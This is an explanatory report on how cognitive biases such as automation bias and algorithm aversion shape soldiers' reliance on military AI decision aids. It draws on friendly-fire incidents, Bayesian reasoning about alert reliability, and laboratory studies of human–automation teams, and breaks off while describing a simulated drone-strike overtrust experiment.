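# Soldiers' trust in military AI: how cognitive bias shapes reliance on automated aids

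## The operator, the aid and the four possible outcomes

Armed forces increasingly give soldiers software that helps them decide what an object is, where to move, what to report and whom to attack. Such a decision aid classifies, ranks, predicts or recommends, and a person makes the decision. Its users during a mission are unit-level operators, who include soldiers, crew members, analysts and junior commanders but not the generals and ministers who set strategy. Operators may follow bad advice that they could have caught, a tendency researchers call automation bias, or reject good advice, known as algorithm aversion.

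Air-defence crews may have only a minute to make this choice. A radar picks up an object heading for a missile battery. The symbol on the screen marks it as an enemy missile, but the officer at the console thinks it moves like a friendly jet returning to base. If the symbol is wrong and they fire, they kill aircrew from their own side, but if it is right and they hold fire, the missile hits them.

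On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery, which fires surface-to-air missiles, shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) apparently coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired because they relied on the software's identification, which was wrong.

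The usual example of the opposite mistake is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own wrong judgement. Forces News quotes a US report that instead says the crew misinterpreted what Aegis showed because of stress and "unconscious distortion of data". A crew that misreads a display has not rejected its advice, so Vincennes is a weaker example of algorithm aversion than its frequent use suggests.

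### The systems in use

Air-defence software has the longest record. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists systems that the United States and other countries have fielded for decades: the Phalanx gun that protects ships at close range, Aegis, Patriot, and loitering munitions of the Harpy class, which circle over an area in search of a target. All of them can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Patriot and Aegis are decision aids whenever the crew decides whether to fire, but a munition that picks its own target is not, because there is nobody for it to advise.

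Combat identification aids help an operator tell friend from enemy. The most common is Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which a ground station, ship or aircraft sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that might have identified the aircraft.

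A targeting decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets for attack. The best-known American one, the Maven Smart System, combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sensors. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which about twenty people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff. US forces have since reportedly used Maven heavily in the war against Iran. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva pool battlefield sensor data and generate recommendations from it. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza.

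A general chatbot is also a decision aid when a platoon leader asks it which of two routes is safer, or when a staff officer acts on its one-page summary of forty reports. Unlike Patriot, it has no fixed task, so its user may have no record of how often it is right about that kind of question.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later work still builds on, separates trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Trust is an attitude, a person's belief that the aid will help in an uncertain situation where a mistake could do harm. Reliance is the person's behaviour, or what they do with the aid's output. Lee and See draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action. Other factors, such as workload, the operator's confidence in their own skill, or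 lack of time, can also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

An operator's reliance on an aid does not always match her trust in it. Suppose an analyst thinks her targeting software confuses lorries with missile launchers, but she has forty candidates to clear before her shift ends, no second source of imagery, and a use directive to work from the software's list. (A use directive is an order or policy directing personnel to use, consult, follow or stop using a named tool.) She approves all forty, relying almost completely on software she trusts little. Now suppose a gunner trusts the identification aid in his sight. When a vehicle comes round a corner at eighty metres, he decides by eye instead of relying on the aid, because querying it would take too long.

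The analyst's position may be fairly common. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two of whom are serving US officers, observe in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023) that operators give many reasons for not trusting AI with their tasks. Yet they note that research on new software finds people often behaving more trustingly, giving websites their personal data and leaving driver-assistance systems unwatched. This evidence shows that the same person can profess distrust and still rely heavily on a system, but because it comes from consumers, it doesn't establish how often this happens in a headquarters.

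The distinction between trust and reliance also affects how to read the research. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) note in *Trusted Partners* that researchers measure trust with questionnaires, with physiological signals such as brain activity, and by watching whether people take a system's advice. Questionnaires measure trust, but counting how often people take advice measures reliance, and researchers who labelled that count "trust" would wrongly record the analyst above as trusting the system.

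### Four outcomes

An aid's advice is right or wrong, and the operator follows it or rejects it. The absence of an alert counts as advice here, because operators normally take it to mean that nothing needs attention. Rejecting the aid's advice is called an override.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator follows it** | Correct decision: the crew fires at a real missile | Error of commission or omission: the crew fires at a friendly jet, or misses a missile that set off no alert. Automation bias makes this outcome more likely |
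| **Operator rejects it** | Lost benefit, sometimes a fatal one: the crew dismisses a correct "civilian" label. Algorithm aversion makes this outcome more likely | Correct override: the crew doubts a false "missile" label and holds fire |

The two errors in the top right-hand cell need separate names because operators have to check for them in different ways. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats both as the usual forms of automation bias. An operator can avoid a commission error by questioning the advice on the screen, but avoiding an omission error means looking for a problem that the aid has not flagged. Lee and See recount an accident in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to do this. The ship's automated navigation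 malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

The two failing cells come from a distinction Parasuraman and Riley drew in 1997 between misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring or poor decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Parasuraman and Riley traced many false alarms to designers who ignored the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are actually hostile, or whatever else the aid is built to detect. Where real threats are rare, an alert from even a good detector can have a low predictive value, which is the probability that an alert, or its absence, is correct. They also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people left supervising it. The US Army took up the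 framework early. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the Army Research Laboratory by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, started from the finding that operators often under-use some automated aids and over-rely on others.

Automation bias, which is narrower than misuse, means giving an aid's output more weight than its accuracy warrants instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice when it is at least as good as the alternative. Kahn and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms and may simply use the aid as its makers intended.

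### When an error is not a bias

The Tornado accident contains an error of each kind, and it is hard to prove bias in either. The Patriot crew committed the error of commission. They first interrogated the aircraft for IFF and got no reply. This check was weaker than it looked, because the software had already used the missing reply as one of its grounds for classifying the track as a missile. An independent check uses information that the aid did not supply or process, such as a wider picture of friendly traffic from headquarters. The battery lacked this picture because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

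The crew had also done what the Army had taught them. The RAF board of inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms, and that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation concluded the crew had fired within existing procedures and rules of engagement. Kahn and colleagues, in the 2024 study, therefore attribute the bias to the organisation: the Army ran Patriot with a bias towards the system, whereas the Navy ran Aegis with a bias towards the human. That seems a better explanation than one that blames the crew's thinking. The outcome may still have been avoidable, since the board thought the software would probably have reclassified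 the Tornado if the crew had waited.

The Tornado crew made the error of omission, though "error" may be the wrong word. They flew on with a dead transponder because no warning came on in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, and the board concluded that the crew did not know of the fault. The crew cannot be said to have over-relied on the warning light, because the ordinary checks agreed with it. The RAF's remedies were a warning that would trigger in every failure mode and a challenge-and-response IFF check with a control authority after take-off.

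A more recent case is stronger evidence of bias, but it is not proof. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired at both, hitting one, whose two crew members ejected and survived. Investigators faulted the ship's crew for relying too much on the accuracy of its technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The IFF system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the watchstanders did not know it was down. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had tagged the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly", and that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

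The incident therefore involved both a faulty aid and misplaced confidence in it, along with several other causes. The cruiser had sailed with its strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days, and crew members ignored or never heard calls to cease fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) named too little joint training, too little forceful backup aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but did not mention over-reliance. The strongest sign of bias is the investigators' finding that the captain's decision was wrong given the "totality of information" available to him, which implies that he had grounds for doubt. However, the public version of the report is heavily redacted and does not establish how much his decision was due to the displays and how much to fatigue, time pressure or misinformation from his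 own team.

Automation bias concerns how much weight an operator gives to advice, and a single outcome is little evidence of that weight. An aid that is right 95 times in 100 will mislead a sensible operator the other five times if the operator has nothing better to go on. Conversely, someone who approves every recommendation unread is biased even when the aid is right. Rejecting correct advice is likewise not aversion if the aid has a poor record in those conditions. Experimenters therefore compare people's answers before and after they see the advice, letting them change their minds, as Kahn and colleagues did with cadets at West Point. In combat, there is no such record of what a crew would have done without the software.

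### Why lower trust is no safer

The Tornado case may suggest that soldiers should trust software less. There is a respectable argument for this, since nobody can recall a missile and a second look often does little harm. Official texts also tend to stress the risk of too much trust. By October 2024, nearly sixty countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, under which states should train personnel to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this emphasis arises because current AI errors tend to look plausible and because people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action.

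Distrust of software leads to restraint only when the software recommends an attack. An operator who distrusts a "civilian" or "friendly" label is more likely to shoot, which on one account is what happened aboard Vincennes. Restraint can also be dangerous, since an air-defence crew that holds fire against a real missile may lose the ship. By December 2024 Houthi forces had tried to engage US Navy assets more than 200 times. Konaev and colleagues warn that too little trust wastes time and leaves capability unused, while too much leads to over-reliance on limited or untested technology. Lowering trust across the board replaces some errors in the top right of the table with errors in the bottom left. Whether that saves lives depends on how accurate the aid is and how common real threats are. Some people may also lower their trust without being told to. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz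 and Kahn, 2023) cites research on algorithm aversion in which people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, even when the algorithm is no worse.

The better aim is calibration, the match between how far a person relies on an aid and how often it is right in those conditions. Lee and See apply the term to trust rather than reliance, and add two refinements that suit military equipment. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows changes in what the system can do. Functional specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function or mode rather than the machine as a whole. The Gettysburg crew arguably lacked resolution, since IFF and the data link had been degrading for weeks and the crew's confidence in them had not fallen to match. More suspicion of Aegis in general would have been a poor solution for a ship under missile attack. The watchstanders needed to discount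 a missing IFF reply that night while still acting quickly on the radar track of a real missile.

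## How much reliance an aid deserves

Whether an operator relied on an aid too much or too little depends on how much reliance it deserved. Much of the answer comes from calculating the probability that an alert is right, using the aid's hit rate (the share of real threats it flags), its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless objects it flags) and the base rate of threats. Whether that probability is high enough to act on depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

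### One thousand vehicles

Suppose software on a surveillance drone examines 1,000 vehicles on the roads around a base, and 20 of them are hostile. The software flags 90% of hostile vehicles and 5% of harmless ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts are right, or about 27%. It is easy to expect a figure near 90%, but 90% is the probability of an alert given a hostile vehicle, and the operator needs the probability of a hostile vehicle given an alert. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

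P(hostile | alert) = P(alert | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(alert)

= (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

The same rule gives the predictive value of silence:

P(harmless | no alert) = (0.95 × 0.98) / (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02) = 0.931 / 0.933 ≈ 99.8%

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a vehicle is hostile are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alert is 18 times as likely from a hostile vehicle as from a harmless one (0.90 divided by 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 18, giving 18 to 49. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the alert is as evidence.

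The 99.8% figure overstates the aid's value. An operator with no software who assumed that every vehicle was harmless would be right 98% of the time, and the aid still fails to flag two hostile vehicles. The 27% figure makes the aid seem less useful than it is. An alert raises the chance that a vehicle is hostile from 2% to 27%, and an analyst who inspects only the flagged vehicles will find 18 of the 20 hostile ones after looking at 67 vehicles instead of 1,000. Analysts should therefore rely heavily on the aid when deciding which vehicles to inspect, but very little when deciding whether to fire.

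### When to act on an alert

Let p be the probability that a vehicle is hostile. Attacking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(wrong attack), and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C(missed threat), where each C is the extra harm that the wrong choice does compared with the right one. Attacking is the less costly choice only if p is greater than

C(wrong attack) / [C(wrong attack) + C(missed threat)]

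At a checkpoint, a missed car bomb could kill several soldiers. If the commander judges this four times as bad as firing on a harmless vehicle, the threshold for firing in self-defence is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and an alert with a 27% chance of being right passes it. In a planned strike on a parked lorry, a drone can keep watching and the unit can attack later. If a wrong attack would be nine times as bad as letting the lorry go for now, the threshold is 90%, and the same alert falls far below it.

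These ratios are invented, and the formula cannot provide real ones. Guards who fired on every alert would hit 49 harmless vehicles to stop 18 hostile ones, which many people would take as proof that the 20% threshold was too low. The formula also assumes that the only options are to attack or do nothing, but a guard with a few seconds can shout a warning or lower a barrier. The 27% probability applies only when the guards know nothing else about the vehicle. If the driver accelerates at the barrier after a warning, the probability rises. The law of war and the unit's rules of engagement limit both decisions, whatever the ratio.

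Operators often have evidence of their own, and the aid's output should change how strong that evidence must be before they act. For the planned strike, an analyst with no aid needs evidence that is at least 441 times as likely if the vehicle is hostile as if it is harmless. An alert from the aid lowers the threshold for her own evidence to 24.5 times, and if the aid raises no alert, the threshold rises to more than 4,000 times. She would be ignoring the aid if she demanded the same evidence in every case, and relying on it far too much if she attacked on the alert alone.

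*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how researchers measure whether an operator relies on an aid as much as she should. They treat her responses to alarms and to silence as separate behaviours, find the cutoff she applies to her own evidence in each case, and compare it with the best one. A person can be well calibrated on alarms but badly calibrated on silence. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) shows that when an operator misjudges how much an aid's output is worth, overall detection can be worse than with no aid.

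### A second sensor

If the unit adds a second sensor with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it will on average flag 16.2 of the 18 hostile vehicles that the first one flagged, and 2.45 of the 49 harmless ones. A vehicle flagged by both is hostile with a probability of 16.2/18.65, or about 87%. That is just below the 90% threshold for the planned strike, but a third independent alert would raise the probability above 99%. If the second sensor does not flag the vehicle, the probability drops from 27% to about 4%.

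If the second sensor only reprocesses the first one's data, it will flag the same 67 vehicles, of which 18 are hostile. The operator sees two alerts, but the probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile is still 27%.

Many real pairs of sensors probably fall in between. Suppose the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, because both mistake the same farm machinery for rocket launchers, and is independent in every other way. A double alert is then correct about 39% of the time. Each sensor's error rate is the same as before, so the unit could discover this only by testing the two together and counting how often they are both wrong about the same vehicle.

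The 87% figure assumes conditional independence. Among harmless vehicles, a false alarm from one sensor must not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same must hold for misses among hostile vehicles. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, apply this condition to a person and an algorithm. It corresponds to a setting in which neither sees the other's answer before giving their own. They call this setting idealised and admit that it may not hold in many real deployments. They also find that requiring both to agree can improve accuracy when the target is rare, because it cuts false alarms. However, it also increases missed threats. In the vehicle example, a unit that waits for two independent alerts misses 3.8 hostile vehicles on average instead of 2.

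A human check may not be independent of the software either. An analyst who opens the image behind an alert, already knowing the software's conclusion, is working from the same pixels and may make the same mistake. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that two correlated errors do not amount to independent confirmation in research, where people and software often draw on the same datasets and assumptions. The Patriot crew's IFF query in 2003 had the same weakness.

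### When the enemy, weather or terrain changes

Manufacturers and testers often summarise an aid by its overall accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. The vehicle aid scores 94.9%, but a device that never raised an alert would score 98%, so high overall accuracy does not show that an aid is useful. It also does not reliably predict how the aid will perform when conditions change.

| Conditions | True alerts | False alerts | Hostile vehicles missed | Chance an alert is right | Overall accuracy |
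|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% | 94.9% |
| Enemy adopts camouflage; hit rate falls to 45% | 9 | 49 | 11 | 16% | 94.0% |
| Dust triples the false-alarm rate to 15% | 18 | 147 | 2 | 11% | 85.1% |
| Unit moves to a road where 200 in 1,000 are hostile | 180 | 40 | 20 | 82% | 94.0% |

Camouflage makes the aid miss more than half of the hostile vehicles, yet its overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point because most vehicles are harmless. On the more dangerous road, the software works exactly as it did in testing and has the same 94.0% accuracy as in the camouflage case, but its alerts are right five times as often. An operator who knew only the accuracy would have no reason to treat the two situations differently, but she should stop taking the absence of an alert as a sign that a vehicle is harmless in the first, and take alerts much more seriously in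 the second.

Adding a person does not necessarily improve an aid's results in conditions it was not built for. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which human–AI teams worked on three difficult tasks. On cases unlike the software's training data, the teams did no better than the software alone.

### Reliability and fit

Some military writers conclude that a good record is not enough to justify relying on an aid. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that commanders should also ask whether the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits the situation.

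He accepts that a track record works reasonably well for software that identifies vehicles, because people can check an identification against the sensor data and retrain the model if it was wrong. He calls this a puzzle, a term he takes from John Kay and Mervyn King for a problem with a right answer that more data can help to find. The enemy's intentions are a mystery, which more data may never resolve. Nobody can know in advance whether a proposed plan will work, and even the outcome may not show whether the plan was sound, since the best available plan can fail and one based on a chance correlation can succeed.

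In his monograph *Fighting with Data* (2026), Pfaff criticises computational reliabilism, which bases trust on testing, robustness across varied circumstances, past successes and failures, and expert judgement. His main objection is that past performance offers little assurance in a new situation, since a model can be right for the wrong reasons. He cites a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He also writes that Scale Donovan, a planning-support platform, cannot do geospatial calculations and would guess if asked to account for terrain or movement rates. A long record of good document summaries would be no reason to trust its estimate of how long a convoy will take.

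Pfaff wants staffs to look beyond a system's record and score how accurately and intelligibly it represents the environment, how plausible its explanations are, and how well it adapts to feedback. They would repeat the scoring in every decision cycle and watch for drift. One measure would be how often incoming data fall outside the range of the training data. Others depend on judgement. Operators would rate how well competing hypotheses explain the evidence, and the commander would compare the result with his or her own threshold for acting.

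The camouflage case supports Pfaff's worry, and it involves a plain classifier, the sort of software for which he thinks a track record is usually enough. But the unit lacks a track record from the right conditions, which would give the classifier's hit and false-alarm rates against camouflaged vehicles in that terrain. Reliabilism as Pfaff describes it already covers robustness and the circumstances of past failures, so for classifiers, "fit" seems to mean reliability measured on the right cases.

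His case is stronger for plans and predictions, though he overstates it. Many judgements about intent imply something observable. If a model repeatedly gives a 70% chance that the enemy will cross a river within two days, the staff can count how often the enemy does. A long run of outcomes can refute the model, though a single one cannot. But a short campaign may not supply enough comparable cases, the enemy adapts, and nobody can observe how a rejected plan would have turned out. In those cases, a commander has to rely on something other than the model's record.

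Pfaff reports no trial in which units with higher scores on his measures made better decisions, so it is unknown whether those measures are the right other grounds for reliance. One of his standards, "cognitive resonance", could do harm. He borrows it from Putnoki and Orosz, who define it as the degree to which a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a commander wrongly expected an attack from the north, an aid that agreed would score high on resonance, but the commander would learn as little from it as from a second sensor that copies the first. Pfaff himself warns that trust based on agreement with human experience can reinforce existing biases, which is hard to reconcile with his proposal to use this standard.

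The imagined scenario that opens his monograph is a better guide. In it, software flags an armoured formation that is too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, and search for radio signals and supply movements that bear on each explanation. Such evidence is more useful the more likely it is under one explanation than under the other. This is the likelihood ratio again, even if nobody can put an exact number on it.

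### What people and aids achieve together

An operator who weighted an aid's output perfectly would, on average, do at least as well as either she or the aid would alone. Experiments show that people usually fall short of this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The subjects included doctors, students and online workers.

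The measure was Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 overall and by 0.27 in tasks where they chose among fixed options. When the person alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than the person by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

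Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the software, but the experiments did not isolate this skill.

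The 2024 figures mostly describe older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* notes that the overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. Where people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. Where people received both, the combination did better by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no gain. Because this comparison is between different studies, something other than feedback may explain the difference.

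The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), then repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results allowed a comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone, and in those the combination did worse by 0.35. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be read with caution. The study also excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so it doesn't cover software like Patriot's. Still, its findings agree with those of the earlier analysis, which drew on a largely separate set of experiments.

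Campagner and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a person and an algorithm together can outperform each one alone only if each catches some of the other's mistakes. Knowing which is more accurate overall is not enough. In seven clinical case studies, they found a "dominance trap", in which people working with a much stronger algorithm stopped correcting errors they could have caught. They also found that a team could still outperform both partners despite some automation bias if the person and the algorithm tended to fail on different cases.

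These results don't show that a unit should remove the person whenever its software scores higher. Many of the experiments measured overall accuracy, which counts a wrong attack and a missed threat as equal, and they tested the AI on the experimenters' own cases rather than against an enemy who had changed tactics. Soldiers may also have less chance than laboratory subjects to learn how far to trust an aid. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning, and an analyst who clears a lorry as harmless may never find out whether it was.

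## Why operators follow wrong advice

An operator may know that her aid makes mistakes, have the means to catch them, and still follow it when it is wrong. Psychologists usually explain this as a gradual process. After a run of correct outputs, checking seems to achieve nothing, so she checks less and gives her attention to other tasks. The aid's recommendation then shapes what she looks for. Evidence against it may be on the screen, but she either fails to take it in or assumes that the aid is more likely to be right. Support for these steps comes from separate experiments, mostly on students, and is stronger for some steps than for others.

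### The founding experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known early experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in much more detail.

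The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges for readings in the red and a map for waypoints, and pressed a button for each one. Over eight flights, 100 of these events required a response. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments were always right.

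Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid missed, while students without an aid overlooked only 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and 23% followed all six. This is better evidence of bias than any of the accidents at sea or in the Gulf, because the students had a perfectly reliable independent check in front of them.

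The students made these errors even though, on average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and commission errors (−0.44) they made, although Skitka's commentary misstates the direction of this result at one point.

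The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. This tradeoff is worthwhile if every event matters equally, but not if one of the 12 is a friendly aircraft.

In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference in either kind of error between people working alone and two-person crews. The second crew member helped to monitor but also had multiplication problems to do, just as a co-pilot would have other duties.

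### How checking fails

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied what people do before they accept wrong advice. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking to open the relevant readings.

Manzey and colleagues expected two feedback loops to govern how much people check an aid's diagnoses. In the first, each correct diagnosis raises trust and makes the next check seem less necessary. In the second, an operator who skips a check and sees nothing go wrong, as is likely with a good aid, learns to skip more. A failure has the opposite effect, and their second experiment indicated that failures affect people more strongly than successes do. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between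 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without a proper check.

In the first of the 2012 experiments, however, the students continued to open more than 90% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, though they opened fewer of the merely useful ones as the sessions went on. Even so, when the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, up to half of the students using it accepted it, although 93% of those working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

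Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept clicking through at their usual pace. This timing suggests that the second group still carried out the check but had stopped paying attention to the results, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". They concluded from the second experiment that people can also follow wrong advice because they check too little, or because they notice contrary evidence and discount it. A headquarters that logged whether its analysts had opened the source imagery would detect only those who checked too little, and would have recorded those 11 students as having checked properly.

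It is less clear where the spare attention goes. In the life-support experiment, students with the most automated aid did better on their secondary tasks, as one would expect if they had shifted effort there. But in Skitka's flight experiment, students with the aid tracked the target with the joystick no better than those without it, and found the session just as difficult. An aid can apparently make people less watchful without improving their performance on other tasks.

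The form of the advice also affects whether operators follow it. Manzey and his co-authors describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to handle ice on the wing or the tail. One aid identified the type of icing, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved pilots' decisions when they were right and made them worse than having no aid when they were wrong, but the harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. Pilots followed its bad recommendations even though the aircraft's movement gave them signs that the advice was wrong. A targeting system that proposes a strike may therefore be harder to resist than one that only labels a vehicle, even if both misidentify the vehicle in the same way.

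A recommendation can even change what people believe they saw. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline-type pilots in simulated flights and found that, when explaining their decisions afterwards, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. After an accident, a crew may honestly report similar false memories. An aid's influence can also continue after people stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased aid kept making its errors without it, and made similar errors on ambiguous cases.

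### Better aids and harder checks

A more accurate aid fails less often, but the operator may be more likely to miss each failure. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

The number of errors that go uncaught is the number the aid makes multiplied by the share its operator misses. Suppose an aid makes 10 errors in 100 outputs and its operator misses 30% of them, so three go uncaught. An upgrade halves the errors to five, but the operator now checks so little that she misses 80% of them, so four go uncaught, one more than before the upgrade. If the upgrade had cut the errors to two, only 1.6 would go uncaught at the same 80% miss rate. An upgrade reduces the number of uncaught errors as long as the aid's error rate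 falls by a larger factor than the operator's miss rate rises.

Some of the decline in checking is reasonable. Suppose each check takes two minutes. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time and a check catches nine errors in ten, the operator finds one error for every 22 minutes she spends checking. If the aid is wrong 2% of the time and checking is hard enough that she catches only half of its errors, she finds one every 200 minutes. An operator who then stops checking summaries of routine reports may be using her time well. For strikes, preventing one attack on the wrong people is worth 200 minutes of checking, but she may not have that long, and she will have done about a hundred checks without finding an error before she catches one.

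In a 2017 systematic review, Lyell and Coiera link automation bias to verification complexity, the difficulty of checking an aid's output. The life-support experiment fits this view. Students checked simple and moderately complex faults almost completely. To check the most complex ones properly, they had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded, and they often skipped this step, especially when they had the most automated aid. Military aids also vary in how hard their output is to check. An analyst can compare a label on a lorry with the picture in a few seconds, but if the software identifies a house as a command post after combining months of phone records and drone footage, checking that properly means repeating much of the analysis.

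In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues tested software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants overlooked errors that the software had not flagged and acted on false alerts, but neither complex tasks nor interruptions made these mistakes more common. This counts against the common assumption that busier operators are always more biased, though the reason may be that a more complex task does not always make advice harder to check. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues reporting that automation bias is particularly strong in ambiguous or rare cases and under time pressure. Advice is harder to check in ambiguous cases, and even a good aid's alerts are often false in rare ones, so people may rely on an aid most in the cases where its advice is least trustworthy.

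### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested the same question in simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said whether it had shown enemies or allies and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

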